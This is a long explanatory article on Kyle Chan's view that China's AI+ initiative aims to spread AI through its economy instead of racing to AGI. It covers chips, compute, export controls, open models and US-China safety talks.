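# Kyle Chan on China's AI strategy: the AI+ initiative and the spread of AI through the economy

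## Kyle Chan, the AI+ initiative and the American idea of an AI race

The AI+ initiative (some sources write "AI Plus") is China's national programme for using artificial intelligence across industry, services and government. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its main text in August 2025 and set goals that run to 2035. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argues that the initiative reflects Chinese policymakers' goal of spreading AI through the economy. Senior American officials, by contrast, tend to describe a race between the United States and China for the lead in a single technology. If Chan is right, having the best models matters less than those officials suppose.

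Before he turned to AI, Chan studied China's high-speed rail programme for his doctorate at Princeton, as he recalls in Brookings' *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*. Foreign firms, under pressure to form joint ventures, shared their know-how with Chinese manufacturers, and specialised Chinese labs then developed their own designs. Chan began to see the same pattern in solar cells, telecom equipment, chips and AI. All these cases involve industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through money, procurement, rules or planning.

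As a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, Chan wrote High Capacity, a newsletter about industrial policy, clean technology and infrastructure in China and India, according to Phenomenal World's author page, *Kyle Chan*. He was the first of five authors on *Full Stack*, a June 2025 report for the RAND Corporation. It covers state support for the layers of the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Chan discussed the report at length on a podcast from the think tank CSIS, *China's AI Industrial Policy with Kyle Chan*. He joined Brookings in October 2025.

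Chan makes most of his case about AI+ in two texts. One is *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), a High Capacity essay of 15 February. The other is *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), a written statement he submitted on 16 April to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, for a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan agreed that the United States has an edge in AI, but argued that China was mostly competing on other things.

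### The race as Americans describe it

In the American account, the goal of the race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Chan's February essay lays out why people think it matters so much who gets there first. On this reasoning, AI systems will at some point become able to improve themselves, with each generation building a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" will transform everything from the economy to warfare. If China reached AGI before the United States, the balance of power between them would be overturned. Chan calls this a "race to the bomb" logic and finds it in the Washington policy community, including among key Biden administration officials. It later became a central reason for export controls, the US-led limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

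The Trump administration has continued to describe AI as a race. A June 2026 Brookings podcast episode, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, opens with clips of the president boasting of a large lead over China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent placing China second and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warning that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, observed that the administration often uses the race to explain why it wants to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. AI companies have also used the idea of a race. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and notes growing calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI".

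Asked in the same episode whether "race" was the right word, Chan said no, because it "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic". The other guest, R. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House official, agreed, but thought that Americans use the race mostly to justify policies after the fact, whereas in China the competition is more "baked into the dynamic". China's newest Five-Year Plan gives Edelman some support. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute picks out its talk of winning "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition". Chan's claim concerns what Chinese leaders are competing for, not whether they are competing.

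The two countries look least alike in spending. In the April testimony, Chan put the combined 2026 spending plans of four American firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion across three years. That averages about $18 billion a year, compared with some $160 billion for each of the four American firms, or roughly nine times as much. This comparison doesn't measure China's total spending, since Alibaba is one investor among several.

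The American spending figure has also grown since Chan testified. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the companies' guidance as of late October to get $720–740 billion for the year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter alone, the four spent more than $210 billion, about four times Alibaba's three-year plan. Chan is mostly referring here to compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, especially frontier models, the most capable at any given time. He concedes that the Americans would be clearly ahead in a contest over nothing but computing power and reaching AGI first.

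### From Internet+ to AI+

The plus sign in AI+ comes from Internet+, a programme the Chinese government launched in 2015 to bring offline business online. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* gives the example of food delivery, where the meal stayed the same but an app now connected the diner, the restaurant and the rider. The 2015 policy paper listed AI as the eleventh sub-item.

Hope (2025), in *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, traces the phrase "AI+" back to at least a three-year AI action plan that officials issued in 2016 under the Internet+ banner. In July 2017 the State Council released the New Generation AI Development Plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). This was a year after DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the world's best human player. The plan already included uses for AI in healthcare, finance, manufacturing,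 education and security. It did not use the term "AI+", but within weeks Chinese newspapers were writing about "AI+Education".

For several years after that, the slogan was used mainly by local governments and in marketing. Shanghai opened a pilot zone in 2019 for AI in research, manufacturing, daily life and transport, and Beijing's city government promoted "AI+health" in 2020. Security companies selling cameras were especially keen on the label, and there were also "AI+" traffic lights. Hope treats all this as typical of Chinese policymaking, in which localities and firms try things for years and the central government adopts what has gained momentum. The evidence fits this account, but any label this loose would appear in hindsight to have been spreading.

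China's central government adopted AI+ in March 2024, in the government work report, its yearly statement of priorities to the national legislature. The 2025 report repeated it and singled out smart vehicles, robots and manufacturing equipment. Officials did not explain what the initiative covered until the State Council did so in August 2025. The consultancy Trivium China summarised its scope as "pretty much everything" in *The AI Plus initiative*.

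Trivium China also gives the most concrete account of the motive. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021. People over 60 now make up around 22% of it, and forecasters expect 32.5% by 2035. Yet the leadership is aiming for average economic growth of at least 4.5% a year over the same period. With fewer workers, that growth has to come from getting more output from the same labour and capital, which economists call raising total factor productivity. In an explainer issued with the August document, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, described AI+ as a way to reshape the path to higher total factor productivity.

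Ministries followed within weeks. The National Energy Administration issued a plan for AI in energy in the first days of September, and the industry ministry announced that it was drafting one for manufacturing. In March 2026, AI+ entered the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy through 2030. By Chorzempa's count in the DigiChina forum, the new plan mentions AI 52 times and includes an AI+ action plan, while its 2021 predecessor mentioned AI six times. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since the 2021 plan predates ChatGPT. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society makes a stronger point in the same forum, that AI used to be one priority sector among many and has become "the organizing logic" for a broad industrial transformation. The plan also briefly mentions exploring general-purpose AI, and some consider such lines important. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become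 Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is combining diffusion with AGI rather than choosing between them.

### The August 2025 document

Formally the text is a set of "opinions", a type of directive that the State Council sends to provincial governments and ministries. The State Council (2025) put the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordination and left each region to adapt the initiative to local conditions. The document contains no budget. Its core is six fields of application:

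| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
| --- | --- |
| Science and technology | large scientific models; open, shared datasets; new methods in philosophy and the social sciences |
| Industry | AI in design, pilot testing, production and operations; farm robots and drones; AI in finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | intelligent assistants and companionship apps; connected cars, AI phones, home robots, wearables |
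| People's livelihoods | AI skills training; virtual teachers; assisted diagnosis; help with elder care and childcare |
| Governance | city operations; public tendering; public security warnings; environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | open-source access; help for developing countries; the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance |

Eight supporting measures follow the fields, covering models, data, compute, the conditions for developing applications, open source, talent, policy and regulation (including finance), and security. Many of the instructions are vague, but a few are quite specific: national pilot bases where developers can test applications, a system for tolerating failed trials, and university course credit for students who contribute to open-source projects. On models, the State Council asks for better basic theory and more efficient training. Trivium China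 noted that there is no reference to AGI or superintelligence.

Chinese companies have built much of their reach abroad on open-source AI. They mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. In the Brookings episode, Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. He also warns that many models described as open are only partly so, since a company can publish the parameters but withhold the training data. Open-weight models give users control, because a firm can run one on its own machines and nobody can cut off its access.

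The document's best-known numbers are the State Council's targets for the use of certain AI devices and programs. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the "penetration rate" of "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This does not mean that AI will be in 70% and then 90% of the economy. The devices are things like connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Geopolitechs translates the same phrase as terminals, agents "and other applications", which makes the category wider by an unknown amount.

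Neither version gives a denominator for the 70% target. Seventy percent of people, households, firms or devices in use would be different targets, and the State Council gave no baseline or counting method to show which it meant. Geopolitechs writes that AI will be a daily necessity for over 70% of people, which is an interpretation, though it may be what was intended. Separate clauses on the economy give no figures. They call for the core industries of the "intelligent economy" to be growing rapidly by 2027 and for that economy to be a major source of growth by 2030. There are no figures for 2035 either, only the aim that China will have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

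The targets are a poor gauge of the industrial change that the rest of the document describes. If enough people replaced an old phone with one with a built-in AI assistant, China could plausibly pass 70% by some counts while its factories ran much as before.

Chan cares about that change, and he describes it using the economist's term "general-purpose technology", which means a technology, such as electricity, that raises output across many sectors once they adapt to it. Once the technology is invented, the gains depend on diffusion, its spread into everyday use by firms, public bodies and households. A model with perfect test scores adds nothing to those gains if nobody outside a laboratory can use it.

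Chan argues that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a technology of this kind and are not organising their policy around a race to AGI, even though some founders of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AGI. The United States leads in compute and in the performance of its best models, while China is pushing hardest on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. He told the committee that the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains will win in the long run.

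## Why Chan says Beijing is not racing to AGI

China's AI founders talk openly about AGI, but its central government hardly mentions it. Chan builds his February essay around this puzzle. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that "our destination is AGI", using the English acronym. Yang Zhilin has said he named his company, Moonshot AI, for its mission to reach AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in an autumn 2025 talk that the industry now regards AGI as certain, and that AGI will lead to a superintelligence that can repeatedly improve itself. This is much the same idea as the intelligence explosion that Americans worry about.

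The central government's documents barely mention AGI. The 2017 AI plan has one passing reference, to research on "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", and the AI+ document has none. In April 2025, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new industrial transformation but did not mention AGI.

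### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Chan thinks officials mostly use it in that weaker sense. His main example is a 2023 Politburo meeting whose official summary included the term. The Party's newspaper, People's Daily, then explained that general AI was the opposite of specialised AI, which can only do the task it was built for.

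The newspaper article only partly supports Chan. It also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as capable of human-like inference, which sounds a lot like AGI. But its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies existing knowledge to a new task, which is roughly what ordinary commercial chatbots already do.

The measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023 are just as hard to classify. Chan reads them as normal AI policy under a different name, with the usual support for compute, data, models and applications. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes their line about "exploring new paths toward AGI" through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. Both descriptions are accurate, because the city was supporting ordinary AI development and also some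 research with a more ambitious aim.

The March 2026 Five-Year Plan, published a month after Chan's essay, covers general-purpose AI about as briefly as the 2017 plan did. Because the term is ambiguous, the passage is weak evidence either way on whether Beijing is racing to AGI.

### Chan's three reasons

Chan says Chinese officials are less interested in AGI than their own companies are, first because people in China are unsure how fast the technology will progress. Many American AI leaders believe that adding more compute to today's language models will be enough to reach AGI, and some expect the consequences soon. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted the full automation of most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Chinese tech leaders rarely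 make such predictions, and Chan treats it as unusual that a senior DeepSeek researcher warned of AI taking over human work in 10 to 20 years. Chinese policy documents give dates for AI adoption, but not for what models will be able to do.

He also finds little belief in China that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead for good, and a country that expects to catch up has less reason to race. At an AGI summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued that once someone shows that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, made the same argument about the internet, which began in the United States before China caught up and led in consumer apps such as WeChat.

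The remaining reason is that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology like the internet, not as a break in human history. "Nobody 'won' the internet," Chan writes; it mattered who made the most of it over the long run. He connects AI+ with older Chinese campaigns to spread computers and digital technology through the economy. In the June Brookings episode, he said people in China are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

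Chan's evidence on catching up has a gap, because Yao and Yang are not officials and the essay's central puzzle is that officials and AI researchers talk about AGI differently. Xi's language is also more competitive than Yao's or Yang's. According to Jamestown, he told the April 2025 Politburo session that China must "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Still, Xi could want China to be ahead without believing that whoever comes second has lost forever, and Chan's argument only requires that Beijing not hold that belief.

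### What a race would look like

Chan thinks it unlikely that Beijing is racing to AGI in secret, because Chinese institutions discuss AGI in public. A think tank under the industry ministry published a report on AI development in January 2026 that explicitly discusses AGI, and there are state-run institutes for general AI in Beijing and Chongqing. If the leadership wanted to hide an interest in AGI, it would presumably tell founders to stop talking about it. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about secrecy, but the institutes also show that parts of the Chinese state are pursuing AGI.

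Chan puts more weight on what Beijing does. If it were racing to AGI, he would expect it to import as many advanced American chips as it could get, take central control of the country's compute, and push companies to stop releasing their best models openly. In February he saw none of this happening.

The chip is Nvidia's H200, which the US government licenses for sale to Chinese companies. In early July 2026, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was set to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". A few days later Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export licensing, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The US government was probably not the only cause of the delay, since Kessler has pressed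 his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Reuters reported in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. Import licences were granted case by case. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licences were thought to allow it up to 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

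A government that wanted as much computing power as possible, as soon as possible, would not do this, so Chan's first sign was still absent in August. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Chinese companies can presumably still train models on the chips they keep abroad, and a government that expected a long race might accept slower training now in exchange for a domestic chip supply that Washington can't cut off. In his April testimony, which Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan himself compares China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project.

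Chan saw no sign in February that the state was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. The summer's H200 shipments went to individual companies, which fits with his observation. China is planning a national computing network, but Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered capacity.

The strongest evidence from open models for Chan's view is Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) said the model looked almost as good as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and he mentioned other very large open models that had recently come out of China. A government trying to guard a lead in a race to AGI would have had good reason to stop these releases.

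Beijing may yet restrict later models. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi again promoted open source, and the heads of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) also notes public reporting that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, and suggests that the labs may be too confident that openness will last. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) warns that such restrictions would make Chinese models less appealing and could reduce their popularity worldwide. If Beijing imposed them anyway, that would be evidence against Chan's view that it is not racing to AGI, but not decisive evidence, because a government might restrict a model that was useful to hackers whatever it thought about AGI.

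Kimi K3 creates a different problem for Chan's argument. In the July explainer, he said the gap between the two countries was much smaller than people had thought. He also spoke of "the race between the U.S. and China", five weeks after he objected to the word "race" in the Brookings episode. I don't think he changed his mind, because he added that the race is also about who uses the models and how.

 

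But if Chinese labs can get this close to the frontier without a state-run push for AGI, Beijing's intentions may matter less to Washington than the February essay implies.

### The case that Beijing does want AGI

In October 2025, four months before Chan's essay, the Jamestown Foundation argued that Beijing is combining AGI with diffusion and that the two support each other. In its account, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, research into general models gives China control over a technology it would otherwise have to get from abroad, and AGI is the long-term result.

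Jamestown's best evidence is about institutions. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city and two national ministries, has the task of building agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI on any translation. In April 2025 Shanghai singled out embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence, among other subfields, in a notice on general AI. Anhui province has a three-year plan for general AI, and a related competition there in 2023 drew more than 300 project teams, some of which could win provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars.

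Jamestown's argument is weaker on national policy. It cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry called for planning both "general large models and industry-specific large models". Here "general" means "not specific to one industry", the same contrast that People's Daily drew. Jamestown also treats the AI+ targets for agents as targets for "applied AGI", although an agent can be useful while far below human level at most tasks. It says that Xi's 2018 speech on AI presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used". If every call for frontier research counts as a call for AGI, it's hard to see what evidence could count against Jamestown's claim.

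Georgetown's CSET raises a harder problem in its study of Wuhan, a city with large computing centres and some 2,000 research and high-tech enterprises. CSET argues that exposing AI to real-world challenges there helps China move toward general AI. Some Chinese developers think similarly. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes building a "brain", giving it hands and feet, and using the results of its actions as a signal for further training. (The translation is Chan's.) If this works, a robot on a factory floor is both an example of diffusion and a step in AGI research, so evidence of deployment can't show which of the two Beijing is pursuing.

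The more useful evidence comes from cases where Beijing has to give something up. It rationed H200s even though this slowed the training of large models at home, and it let Moonshot release Kimi K3, which gave foreign competitors a near-frontier model. Both choices are hard to explain if reaching AGI first is Beijing's top priority. But neither refutes Jamestown, because a government that wants AGI eventually and on its own hardware would likely also ration foreign chips.

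Jamestown predicted more prescriptive targets for model capability, and a national target of that kind would be better evidence for its view. The numerical targets in the AI+ document are for how widely AI is used. Figures on how the state divides research money between general AI and applications would also help.

The evidence favours Chan's narrower claim that Beijing is not running an all-out, state-driven race to AGI. In his April testimony he goes further, saying that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI", which is too strong given the institutes they fund. The record best fits a government that has some long-term interest in AGI but ranks it below chip self-sufficiency and industrial growth.

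### Safety and slowing down

In his April testimony, Chan argues for US-China cooperation on AI safety because of the risk of misuse, a reason that would hold even if Beijing were racing to AGI. Criminals or terrorists could use both American and Chinese models for cyberattacks or bioweapons. A sophisticated attacker could split its requests among several companies in both countries, so that no single company saw enough to be suspicious. Chan also cites findings, including some by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that Chinese models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules.

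He therefore asked Congress to consider common safety protocols and communication channels with China, possibly including a way to share information about suspicious patterns of use. He expected "a difficult uphill battle" because the two governments trust each other so little.

In September 2026 the discussion turned to whether AI development should slow down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected experts' reactions to new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if the United States is considering a pause, it must get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. Chan discussed the subject with Elham Tabassi and Thomas Wright on the Brookings episode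 *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), which covered runaway AI, regulation and competition with China.

If Chan is right that Beijing is not racing to AGI, a slowdown looks somewhat less dangerous for the United States, because an American pause would not give Beijing a victory it was seeking. But Chinese labs would keep improving during the pause. Chan said in June that it would be bad for the United States if China were first to a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong cyber abilities, and could test it on American defences. He wants the United States to keep its lead in that area. The demand for Chinese restraint therefore makes sense even if he is right about Beijing's motives.

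Within months of Chan's testimony, the US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the president's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

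Treasury Secretary Bessent set out the plans for the next round on 10 November, before a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides were to share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The channel is close to what Chan had asked for in April, and shared testing methods could be a start on common protocols. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

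## How the state supports chips, compute and open models

Beijing supports AI at every layer of the stack, though it isn't in an all-out race to AGI. In *Full Stack*, a RAND report led by Chan, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) wrote that private tech firms still drive most of the sector's growth. They expected state support to speed China's progress and help keep it at least a close second to the United States. But they called some of it wasteful and doubted that even massive spending could easily overcome the shortage of advanced chips.

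### Power and chips

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. In his April testimony, Chan (2026) said that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. Over four years, it added as much capacity as the entire US grid has. Capacity is the most that a plant can produce, and solar and wind farms usually produce much less, so the comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage. But China can build and connect power plants quickly, while American AI companies increasingly warn that they can't get enough power.

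Chan cites an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 2024 figure and about 9% of US demand. He wants federal and local governments to speed up permits, put more resources into approving grid connections, and deal with shortages of transformers and high-voltage transmission equipment.

Chips are much harder for China. In 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030, but Chan thinks American restrictions made self-sufficiency urgent. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and the Biden administration imposed export controls in 2022 and 2023.

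Much of the state's money goes through government guidance funds, which invest public capital in chosen industries. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. A dedicated national fund, known as the "Big Fund", invests in chips. The government also supports equipment makers such as SiCarrier, AMEC, NAURA and SMEE, and Huawei coordinates much of their work with the chip factories.

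Chinese chipmakers have gained a large share of their home market, of which Nvidia had 90% or more before 2023. In 2025 domestic chips made up 41%, about half of them from Huawei, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan gave the committee. Nvidia's share then fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to IDC data reported by TechNode (*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). In the same data, the four next-largest Chinese suppliers had another 19% between them (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the total domestic share above half in July.

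The shipment figures suggest that IDC is counting chips rather than computing power. If so, these shares overstate China's progress, because a Huawei chip counts the same as a more powerful one from Nvidia. IDC also did not specify which Nvidia products it included.

According to Chan's testimony, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. That plan looks plausible, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips of all types in the first half, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in the year, but it seems to be well behind. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market in the first half, which implies a total of about 2 million. Cambricon's 5% share would then be around 100,000 chips, and it would have to ship four times as many in the second half to meet its target.

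### Why fabrication is the bottleneck

China can design good AI chips but struggles to manufacture enough of them. Chip factories use lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns are easiest to print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, can't sell them to China. Chinese factories have to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. DUV light has too long a wavelength to print the finest patterns in one pass, so the factories split each pattern into several and print them one after another. Every extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, so each wafer yields fewer working chips and each chip costs more.

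Chan cites a Nikkei report that SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. SMIC is testing China's first immersion DUV machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV prototype, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a late-November article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang calling the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck.

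Huawei makes up for weak individual chips by linking many of them together. Training a large model means splitting the work between chips that constantly exchange results, so fast connections can matter as much as the speed of each chip. Systems such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Atlas 950 SuperPoD perform well as a whole but use more power than comparable American systems. China can supply the power, but supplying the chips is harder, because clusters of weaker chips need more of them and they have to come from the same overstretched factories.

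### Data centres, vouchers and laboratories

China is also trying to get more out of the chips it has. Its national computing network grew out of the "East Data, West Compute" policy, which officials conceived in 2020 and formalised in 2021. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes computing hubs across the country, meant to correct the imbalance between the crowded east and the emptier west, where clean energy is abundant.

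The network has had serious problems. In *China's AI industrial policy*, his newsletter summary of the RAND report, Chan (2025) mentions poorly built data centres and says that China's compute capacity still lags far behind America's. The RAND report also criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies. MERICS's *China's AI development model* warns that the effort could fragment and waste money if its many participants don't coordinate. Such waste is especially harmful to China because export controls make it hard to replace a badly used chip.

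Local governments also subsidise the users of data centres. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and others issue compute vouchers, which AI startups can exchange for data-centre time to train or run models. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts the typical value at $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang province has offered up to 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Shenzhen's first batch, in March 2025, was worth nearly 200 million yuan and went to about 40 firms, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. That is an average of roughly 5 million yuan per firm.

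Such sums can help a small company get started, but they're tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* notes that officials also want the vouchers to make better use of data centres built in a boom that has perhaps outpaced demand. China may have idle data centres and a shortage of advanced chips at the same time, since a centre that is badly built or has old chips is little use for training a large model.

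State-backed laboratories do work that companies might neglect. Local governments set up labs such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which Chan credits with a key role in basic research, industry standards and training researchers. The state-backed Peng Cheng Lab gets companies and institutes to pool resources for training large models. The purposes of these labs are better documented than their contribution to China's best models, most of which come from private companies.

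Chan says that American AI companies share less of their most advanced research than they used to, and that university researchers can't afford as much compute as the companies have. The National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme provides some compute, but Chan calls federal support fragmented and recommends a larger programme for academics and other non-commercial researchers. It would fund long-term research with no immediate commercial payoff.

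### Do export controls work?

Chan thinks export controls slow China's AI labs now but may strengthen its chip industry later. The controls have made large-scale compute harder to get, but Chinese labs have stayed close behind the leading American ones. Chan attributes this to some mix of more efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented overseas, distillation and other factors. The controls have also pushed Chinese labs to work with Huawei and Cambricon, giving those companies customers for chips that might otherwise have struggled to compete with Nvidia's.

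Chan told Congress to keep using export controls to deny China's military American technology and to protect the American lead in frontier models, but to put most of its effort into strengthening American AI. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for CSIS, Wessner (2026) similarly concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

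The most serious argument for tighter controls is that, if an intelligence explosion is close, the United States has only a short time in which its lead in compute could be decisive. Tighter controls would also slow China down, which would make it safer for American companies to slow down themselves. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, attributes this argument to Anthropic and many China hawks. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

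Rhodium estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through US cloud companies. In the other, it enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
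| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chan is right that strict controls turn slow growth in Chinese chip output into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold on Rhodium's numbers, the same as with supervised access and slow growth. In 2027, the lead would have been much larger than with supervised access. So the backlash Chan describes wouldn't make strict controls a mistake by 2030. The backlash would matter more after 2030, when China would have a strong chip industry and Washington would have fewer ways to slow it down.

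Selling more chips now is also unlikely to weaken China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing had already switched to promoting domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026) quotes Harding, of CSIS, as saying that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold China's industry back. Chan may well be right about past controls, but that is a weak reason to loosen them now.

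Washington has since moved towards enforcement. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres, one of the workarounds on Chan's list. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, mostly in Southeast Asia. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is still an inconsistent mix of the two policies, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation.

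### Getting more from less compute

Scarce compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now, which is easier on Nvidia chips, and adapting to domestic chips that Washington can't cut off. It also gives them a strong reason to make models more efficient, for example by using a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, for every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token.

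Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, and uses 16 experts per token, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The article estimates that 50 billion parameters are active, which is exactly 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896. That calculation treats every parameter as part of an expert. Some parts of such a model normally run for every token, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

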